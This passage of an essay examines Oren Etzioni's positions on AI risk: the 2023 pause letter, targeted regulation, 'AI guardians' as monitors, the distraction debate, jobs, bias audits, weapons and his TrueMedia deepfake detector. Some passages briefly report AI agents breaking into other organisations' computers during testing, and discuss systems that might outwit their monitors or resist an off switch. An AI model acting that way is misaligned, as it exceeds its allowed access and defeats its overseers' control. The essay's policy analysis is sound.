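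At Aspen, Etzioni called the extinction warnings "alarmism" and said that the most extreme kind assumes AI will become "a being with its own will". But the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, had explicitly denied making this assumption. It wrote in 2022 that the danger comes "not from AI's potential malevolence or consciousness, but from its competence". Etzioni called the institute's president, Max Tegmark, a "doomer" in 2026.

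### What the pause letter asked for

On March 22, 2023, a little over a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs couldn't arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose one. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside auditors would check compliance. Other AI research could continue.

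The institute also asked for lasting measures, including new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-made content, and legal liability for harm that AI causes. Besides extinction, its reasons included propaganda and job loss, which came before loss of control in the letter.

The letter has about 31,800 signatures. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of today's AI, advised on the text and signed it. Musk also signed, as did Bart Selman, a past president of the association whose fellows Etzioni surveyed in 2016. Etzioni isn't in the sample of prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute attached to a copy of the letter that May, and his remarks at Aspen make it very unlikely that he signed.

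### His objections at Aspen

Etzioni said that a six-month moratorium would give a lead to foreign competitors, who wouldn't abide by it. He had been making this argument since at least September 2017, when he wrote in the New York Times that if the United States slowed down, "nations like China will overtake us". A person can accept this argument without thinking that AI is safe. Hinton refused to sign the letter for much the same reason, saying that the research would happen in China if it didn't happen in America.

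The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that six months isn't long enough for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by being first to build something uncontrollable. But it admitted that the new safety rules and institutions would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause long enough for that work might well be long enough for a rival to gain ground. So the institute's answer depends on the letter's other condition, that all the key actors stop together, and Etzioni thought they wouldn't.

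He had been more hopeful about weapons. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, a 2017 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he and his father wrote that a pause in developing autonomous weapons "seems sensible" until nations could agree on limits. They wanted to find out whether Russia, China and North Korea would accept a ban on fully autonomous ones. It's hard to see why that agreement would be easier to get than a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Armies keep weapons programs secret, and any weapon with software has some autonomy, whereas only a few companies could train such models, and they needed enormous amounts of computing power to do it.

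Etzioni added that the moratorium might help Elon Musk catch up with the leading labs. That was a reasonable suspicion, since Musk started an AI company, xAI, the same year. The letter's terms would have allowed a company behind GPT-4 to keep training until it matched GPT-4, but not to go further. This would have hurt OpenAI commercially, but it has little bearing on whether a pause would have made anyone safer.

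Etzioni complained that the letter was "vague in so many ways", and the institute partly conceded this. In its FAQ, it included the question of what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. It answered that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it didn't name one. It also didn't explain how anyone would show that a system was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter's longer-term requests were more definite, and Etzioni himself wanted several of them, including liability and watermarks.

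Etzioni could see only a symbolic motive for such a letter, as an expression of the feeling that things were moving too fast. He mentioned a poll, without naming the pollster, in which 72 percent of Americans wanted AI to slow down and 8 percent wanted it to speed up. He asked how to turn that feeling into policies that would do some good, but said he wasn't a policy expert and left the question to his audience.

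Etzioni was largely right about the signers. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, wrote to 143 of the earliest signers, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter also gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The sample is small and self-selected, but nothing in it suggests that Etzioni had misread the signers.

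The letter may still have had some effect, although Etzioni said that "nothing gets accomplished". Six months later no lab had paused, but Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI. During those months the White House got safety commitments from AI companies, and Britain organised an international summit on AI safety. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the letter, since ChatGPT had alarmed many people by itself. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done harm because it was "virtue signaling" and damaged its authors' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

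### Regulating uses, not research

Etzioni had met President Biden that summer with a group of other experts, and each had three minutes to speak. He used his to ask for AI that helps people with disabilities and for easier immigration for skilled AI workers. He was dry about the voluntary safety principles that seven AI companies had just accepted at the White House. "I think they're lovely, lovely principles," he said. "Can we get to work now?" He liked the parts on transparency and on testing before release, but he wanted to add three things:

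- Governments should regulate the deployment of AI and leave research relatively free. He thought that restrictions on stem cell research had done a lot of damage.
- They should regulate particular applications, such as weapons that kill without a human in the loop, and not the technology as a whole.
- Somebody should settle who is liable. If ChatGPT hands out instructions for making a bioweapon, he asked, who is responsible?

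These ideas were several years old. In 2016 he and his father had proposed "AI Guardians", AI systems that would oversee other AI systems. UW CSE's *We need "AI guardians" that adhere to human law and values* (2016) summarises their reasons: AI systems learn, so they can drift away from their programmers' instructions; they are becoming too opaque for people to check; and they increasingly make decisions without human input. The Etzionis' example in the 2017 article was a driverless car that notices other cars speeding and learns to speed too. A guardian would hold it to the speed limit, though a seriously ill passenger could override the guardian, because humans keep the final say.

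The Etzionis compared a guardian to a circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring it protects. A guardian wouldn't need to be smarter than the system it oversees, only smart enough that the system couldn't outwit it. This requirement is odd in an argument by Etzioni, because a machine with no goals of its own wouldn't try to outwit a guardian, just as electricity doesn't try to outwit a circuit breaker. It makes sense if a machine pursuing an ordinary task might work around obstacles, as his critics had been saying. The Etzionis also admitted that they knew of no perfect answer to the question of who guards the guardians.

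In March 2023 *Issues in Science and Technology*, which had published their article, recommended it to readers in *Call for Pause on Advancing AI Systems* (2023). An editor chose the article, which doesn't mean that either man supported the pause. In it they had called the threat from runaway superintelligence "too speculative" to justify slowing AI down across the board.

Etzioni put his proposals in the form of rules in the New York Times essay, which The Community Voice's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reprints. He thought Asimov's laws of robotics elegant but ambiguous, since nobody can say exactly what counts as harm, and offered three rules of his own. He later added two more in *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, an article for Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine. The full list runs:

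1. Don't make AI into a weapon.
2. An AI system is subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator.
3. It must disclose that it is not human.
4. It may not keep or reveal confidential information without the explicit approval of the source.
5. It must not increase any bias that already exists.

The rule about operators is the most important. Under it, "My A.I. did it" would be no excuse, even if nobody could have anticipated what the system did. If a driverless car crashed, its owner would be responsible at first, and the manufacturer would then take on a share to the extent that a defect was to blame. Etzioni wanted existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to apply the rules in their own fields, and he didn't want a new agency. He took a similar position in May 2023, when he told an audience in Seattle that officials should enforce the laws they had and that he didn't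 want to rush into sweeping new regulations, according to Cascade PBS's *Living With Artificial Intelligence with Oren Etzioni* (2023). That month he asked Der Spiegel whether a single law should cover everything from chatbots to the control of nuclear weapons. "We need targeted regulation," he said, in the English excerpts on the website of the novelist Arnon Grunberg.

There are good reasons for this approach. A medical regulator knows more about what can go wrong in a hospital than a general AI office would, and courts already know how to divide blame for a car crash. Amitai added that industry tends to capture the agencies that enforce very broad laws, as he thought the big American banks had done.

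But the scheme suits narrow AI best. When Etzioni drew it up, a program that drove a car did nothing else, so it was clear which agency should deal with it. He said the surprise of ChatGPT was that one system could do almost anything. The same model can help with homework, give medical advice and explain how to make a weapon, and if the model itself is at fault, it makes little sense for each agency to discover that separately. A scholar at Yale and the Hastings Center had already replied to the Etzionis in Issues in Science and Technology's *Eyes on AI* that existing laws and regulators were "sadly inadequate", while agreeing that fears of extinction didn't justify regulating all AI development.

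Etzioni's rules didn't apply only to uses of AI, but also to the technology itself. In the New York Times he demanded that any AI have an "impregnable 'off switch'", whatever it is used for. This is the rule that matters most if a system might resist control.

Exempting research from regulation is harder to defend now than it was in 2023. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did so while their makers were testing them, so rules that began at deployment would have come too late. Oversight in biology also begins at the research stage. The interviewee in Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* points out that anyone who wants to make a deadly bird flu more contagious in a laboratory needs very careful government oversight, if they can do it at all.

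Liability can make companies more careful, but it has a different limit, since it works through courts after the damage is done. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017) had noted that regulation, too, usually follows a disaster, and that many people would rather plan ahead with AI. Waiting is tolerable for a car crash, but liability could not work after an extinction because no one would be left to bring a case.

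### Calls to slow down since 2025

In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further than the six-month pause, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed the call. Etzioni's objection about foreign rivals applies more strongly to this open-ended ban than to the pause, though his complaint that a short moratorium achieves nothing no longer applies. By 2026 he at least agreed with Tegmark that companies can't be left to regulate themselves.

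In August 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition for a global effort to slow AI development. Axios reports that they explicitly accept that no lab can slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Oren Etzioni said something similar at Aspen as a reason not to pause, whereas the signatories conclude that everyone should slow down together. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing the technology was "in everyone's interest". Amitai Etzioni had dismissed Altman's call for regulation as "just PR" when Der Spiegel mentioned it in 2023.

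## The harms he put first, from job loss to election deepfakes

In April 2016 Etzioni told the Seattle technology site GeekWire that existential risk was "just way overblown", but that there was "a very real concern" about jobs. In October he told Scientific American that the long-term discussion shouldn't "distract us from the real issues". Daniel Weld, who wrote the 1994 paper on obedient software with him, made the same argument in lecture slides at the University of Washington, calling fear of runaway AI "a dangerous distraction". But Weld's list of real issues included the sorcerer's apprentice, the story of a broom enchanted to carry water that floods the house because nobody can stop it. Muehlhauser and Russell were worried about a similar problem.

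### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The distraction argument needs three premises:

1. The attention and money available for AI's problems are limited.
2. Talk of extinction uses up some that would otherwise go to near-term harms.
3. Near-term harms deserve it more, because they are worse or more certain.

Near-term harms are more certain, but a less likely harm can still deserve attention if it is large enough. Etzioni dealt with this by treating existential harm from AI as extremely unlikely. He told GeekWire that an asteroid was much more likely to annihilate life than AI was to "turn evil". Asteroids that big hit the Earth about once in a hundred million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. He gave no evidence that the risk from AI was lower than that.

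*Nature* made the distraction argument in a 2023 editorial, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. The answer depends on whether concern about one displaces concern about the other. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered several ways this might happen, such as talk of extinction increasing hype and investment, or leading politicians to write laws for machines that don't exist yet. They found little evidence of either. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues do concede some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which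 has a stake in the answer, and the California case doesn't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Every group rated those harms as more likely than extinction.

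One result did fit Etzioni's view. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, and it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment.

So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or job loss. But people can rate both problems highly, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The evidence on these is only suggestive. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that funding for AI ethics organisations continued as worry about extinction grew.

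By autumn 2024 Etzioni was also objecting to delay. On a podcast by the venture capital firm Aleph, he called the most extreme alarmists "damaging" because they used a speculative argument to slow down AI in medicine and elsewhere. This objection could be valid even if talk of existential risk distracts nobody from near-term harms.

### Jobs

In 2016, Etzioni told GeekWire that in an AI utopia people would have "income guaranteed because their machines are working for them", and would spend their time on art, science and each other. He doubted Americans would choose this, since they tend to use labour-saving technology to get more work out of people. He thought nobody could predict the long-run effect on jobs. Nearly everyone once worked in farming and hardly anyone does now, yet people found other jobs. In the short run he expected "very real disruption", with routine office work going first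 and work for Uber drivers disappearing within 20 years.

In 2017 he proposed in Wired that displaced workers should become caregivers. He told GeekWire that retraining coal miners as "data miners" wouldn't work for everybody, because many people hadn't finished high school. Caring for children or keeping old people company takes less retraining, and he thought people would always prefer a human companion to a robot. He admitted the biggest problem was who would pay. He called a universal basic income "a wonderful idea", but didn't expect a country without universal health insurance to adopt one. Paying people for a service seemed easier to sell to voters.

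The weakness he identified is serious. Care work already pays badly because many people who need it can't afford it, and many former truck drivers looking for the same jobs would push wages down further unless the government put in a lot of money.

GeekWire also asked him whether it was worth preparing for something so uncertain. He compared it to the big earthquake that will hit Seattle some day, and said "Heck yeah," the city should prepare, even though nobody knows what the earthquake will break. He said the work has to begin early because retraining is slow. People worried about superintelligence make the same argument, but three years later he rejected it, saying there would be ample time to act once a canary had collapsed.

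By 2024 he was calmer about jobs, telling Aleph that AI's effect on them was "perhaps overstated". He had also turned against basic income. He was "very opposed" to sending people checks that they could use to avoid work or spend on drugs and gambling, and preferred that the state guarantee housing and medical care. He said that AI couldn't replace even the most junior programmer, because customers make vague requests and somebody has to find out what they mean. He warned, "Never mistake a clear view for a short distance," but change came fairly quickly in this case, and two years later AI does a substantial part of the work of building AI.

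### Bias and automatic audits

Etzioni was most specific about how harm happens when he discussed bias. He told Scientific American in 2016 that a bank's loan program can discriminate without using race or sex as a variable, because it has access to many other facts about each applicant, and some, such as zip code, can stand in for race. He said that a person would find this "very, very hard" to detect, so he wanted another program to check for it. This was one of the jobs he had in mind for his AI guardians.

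In July 2019 he wrote an article for Wired titled "High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited". Such an audit can test a bank's loan program without examining its internal workings. The auditing program submits thousands of invented applications in matched pairs, identical except for one detail such as the applicant's name or address, and compares the decisions. If the decisions differ systematically with that detail, the bank needs to explain why.

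Auditing outcomes suits his doubts about transparency, because nobody has to explain how the program works. He had told Pasovsky in 2018 that we don't really know how judges reach their decisions either, and that forcing companies to make algorithms transparent would produce lip service. An audit still requires somebody to decide which differences are unfair. A zip code can stand in for race and also help predict whether a person will repay a loan, and no auditing program can decide how a bank should treat it.

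### Weapons and concentrated power

The 2018 version of Etzioni's rules for AI began with a ban on weaponizing it. In July 2019 he published an article in The Hill called "We have the basis for an international AI treaty". By the 2023 Aspen Forum he sounded much less hopeful. According to the Technology Policy Institute transcript, he said AI would let people kill "a lot more efficiently" and an arms race was already under way. He said inspectors can look for uranium enrichment, but AI is "in a computer somewhere". The only thing that worried him more than the Pentagon building AI weapons was adversaries building them more effectively.

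That fear is reasonable, but it leaves little of the ban. Max Tegmark had suggested a way out when he and Etzioni appeared on the Seattle radio station KUOW in 2017, noting that governments had cooperated to ban biological weapons. Most countries have kept to the biological weapons ban even though laboratories are easy to hide, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale.

In a 2017 paper on autonomous weapons, Etzioni and his father used "autonomy" to mean that a machine can decide what to do from information it has collected itself, and then do it, according to The Atlas Society's *Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni, “Pros and Cons of Autonomous Weapons”*. They did not mean to imply that the machine has a will.

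He added concentrated power to his worries in December 2023, telling GeekWire that "the consolidation of power in AI is a huge risk". His remedy was open-source models, which anyone can download, run and change. He said volunteers had produced Linux, a free operating system, even though Microsoft had put billions of dollars into Windows. He hoped for "a Linux of language models" and thought the government should help by providing resources.

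But open models help everyone, including people who want to deceive voters. In the same interview, Etzioni asked for watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-made. A company can add them to its own service's output, but someone who has downloaded an open model can remove the code that adds them.

### Cheap fakes and the coming election

False information became his main subject. He had written about "AI-based forgery" for Harvard Business Review in March 2019, and The New York Times' *An A.I. Researcher Takes On Election Deepfakes* calls him one of the first researchers to warn that a new kind of AI would speed up the spread of disinformation. He saw election lies as older than generative AI, telling GeekWire in December 2023 that people had seen them in earlier elections but that they had become "cheaper, easier to do".

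That month he also spoke to the Associated Press, whose article Fortune (2023) carried. "I expect a tsunami of misinformation," he said of the 2024 American election. "I can't prove that. I hope to be proven wrong." He said he was "completely terrified". He was thinking of deepfakes, which are images, sound or video made or altered with AI to pass as real. They might falsely show President Biden being rushed to a hospital, a run on the banks, or bombings.

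Timing was central to his fear of election deepfakes. He told Aleph that a fake might appear 48 hours before the vote, or on election day, and change what people did before anyone could debunk it. The stock market recovered quickly after a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon pushed it down, but an election would not be rerun. In January 2024, someone used a fake recording of Biden's voice in phone calls telling tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters to stay home from the primary.

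He also cited Slovakia, where a fake recording of a liberal candidate planning to rig the vote spread days before the 2023 election. According to Madrona's *IA Summit 2024* (2024), he said deepfakes had already influenced the outcome there. The Associated Press reported only that people shared the recording as real despite fact-checkers' efforts, which doesn't show that it changed the result.

By September 2024, Etzioni was describing a subtler danger. He told Aleph that very little would turn a diehard Democrat into a Trump supporter. He thought the biggest effect was on trust, because after enough fakes people can no longer tell what's real, and anyone can dismiss a genuine video as AI-generated.

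In February 2024, by contrast, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) argued that the leading technological threat to that year's elections was the spread of false and hateful material on social media, not the creation of content with AI. This is also a distraction argument, this time directed at people like Etzioni. If the main limit on fakes is how many people they reach, making them easier to produce matters much less than it seems.

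### TrueMedia.org

Etzioni traced his project to a 2023 meeting with President Biden, where the social media critic Tristan Harris described what deepfakes might do. Etzioni left "quite afraid". He looked for tools that journalists and election officials could use to expose a fake quickly, and found that intelligence agencies and companies such as Microsoft had some but the public didn't.

In January 2024 he announced TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit funded by the charitable foundation of Uber co-founder Garrett Camp. The announcement, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2024), said that the cost of AI forgery had "plunged sharply" and again predicted a tsunami. In April the group gave approved journalists and fact-checkers access to its deepfake detector, and on September 18 it opened the tool to everyone, according to *TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public* (2024).

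TrueMedia users pasted in a link to a social media post or uploaded a file. The system ran the image, video or audio through several detectors and gave a verdict within about a minute. Some of the detectors came from companies and universities, and six were TrueMedia's own. Because detectors use different statistical traces and miss different fakes, a combination can be more accurate than any one of them, as long as they don't all fail on the same material. Etzioni limited the tool to judging whether someone had used AI to make or alter a file, not whether a claim was true.

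TrueMedia put its accuracy at about 90 percent, NewsNation reported. How far users can trust its warnings depends on what share of the uploaded files are fake. Suppose the detector catches nine in ten fakes and clears nine in ten genuine files. If 500 of 1,000 files are fake, it flags 450 fakes and 50 genuine files, so most of its warnings are right. If only 50 are fake, it flags 45 fakes and 95 genuine files, so about two thirds of its warnings are wrong. Marketplace's *Deepfake detectors promise to tell truth from AI-generated fiction. Do they work?* (2024) counted about 40 start-ups working on detection, none of which could promise complete accuracy. When something online outraged him, Etzioni himself would slow down and ask who had really shared it.

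Most users were news organisations and fact-checkers, along with what he called a "somewhat haphazard assortment of concerned citizens". They used it to debunk fakes during the Indian election, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, used it to identify accounts spreading disinformation in Europe. Few people from political campaigns were interested. By September users were sending in thousands of items a week, including some from dating scams.

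Etzioni at first worried about the number of fakes, but he came to worry more about how many people saw each one, since a single video shared by Elon Musk could matter more than 10,000 that hardly anyone watched. This brought him much closer to the NYU centre's view, because Musk's reach had nothing to do with what a video cost to make.

Etzioni closed TrueMedia after the election. GeekWire reported in January 2025 that the service had analysed more than 60,000 items with a team of about 15, including volunteers and interns. It was expensive to run. The group had considered raising more money or becoming a business, but a business didn't fit its charter, and Etzioni had always seen it as a project for 2024. TrueMedia's *In the media* page dates the release of its code to January 27. Georgetown University later took over the project, according to *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown’s McCourt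 School*. The new TrueMedia also assesses text and judges whether content is false, both of which Etzioni had avoided.

### The tsunami that didn't come

Etzioni told GeekWire when he announced the closure, "There wasn't the tsunami of disinformation that we were worried about." There were many deepfakes, but fewer than he had expected, and he acknowledged he had been wrong.

Studies of the year's elections support him on this. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections that Wired had collected worldwide, and found no intent to deceive in half of them. For each of the others, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms during major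 elections that year. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers see only some of what circulates, but the figure would have to be far too low for there to have been a tsunami of AI misinformation.

Etzioni was right that AI had made forgery cheaper, but wrong to think that cost had been limiting it. Anyone prepared to interfere in a national election could already afford a few hundred dollars, and ordinary falsehoods did well without AI, as the headline of Fortune's *How election misinformation thrived online during the 2024 presidential race* (2024) suggests.

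None of this tests his later claim about trust, because counting fakes can't show how many people stopped believing genuine videos. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (2025), a survey of 1,000 American adults, found that four in five had some worry about AI's role in election misinformation. It linked stronger worry to following the news, especially on television, but not to using AI tools. If doubt about what is real is itself harmful, warnings like Etzioni's may have added to the harm.

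He still thought society was unprepared for a large, coordinated attack using generative AI. "It did not materialize in 2024," he told GeekWire. "That doesn't mean that it's not coming." This is a fair argument, and people worried about superintelligence had been making the same one to him about that risk for ten years.
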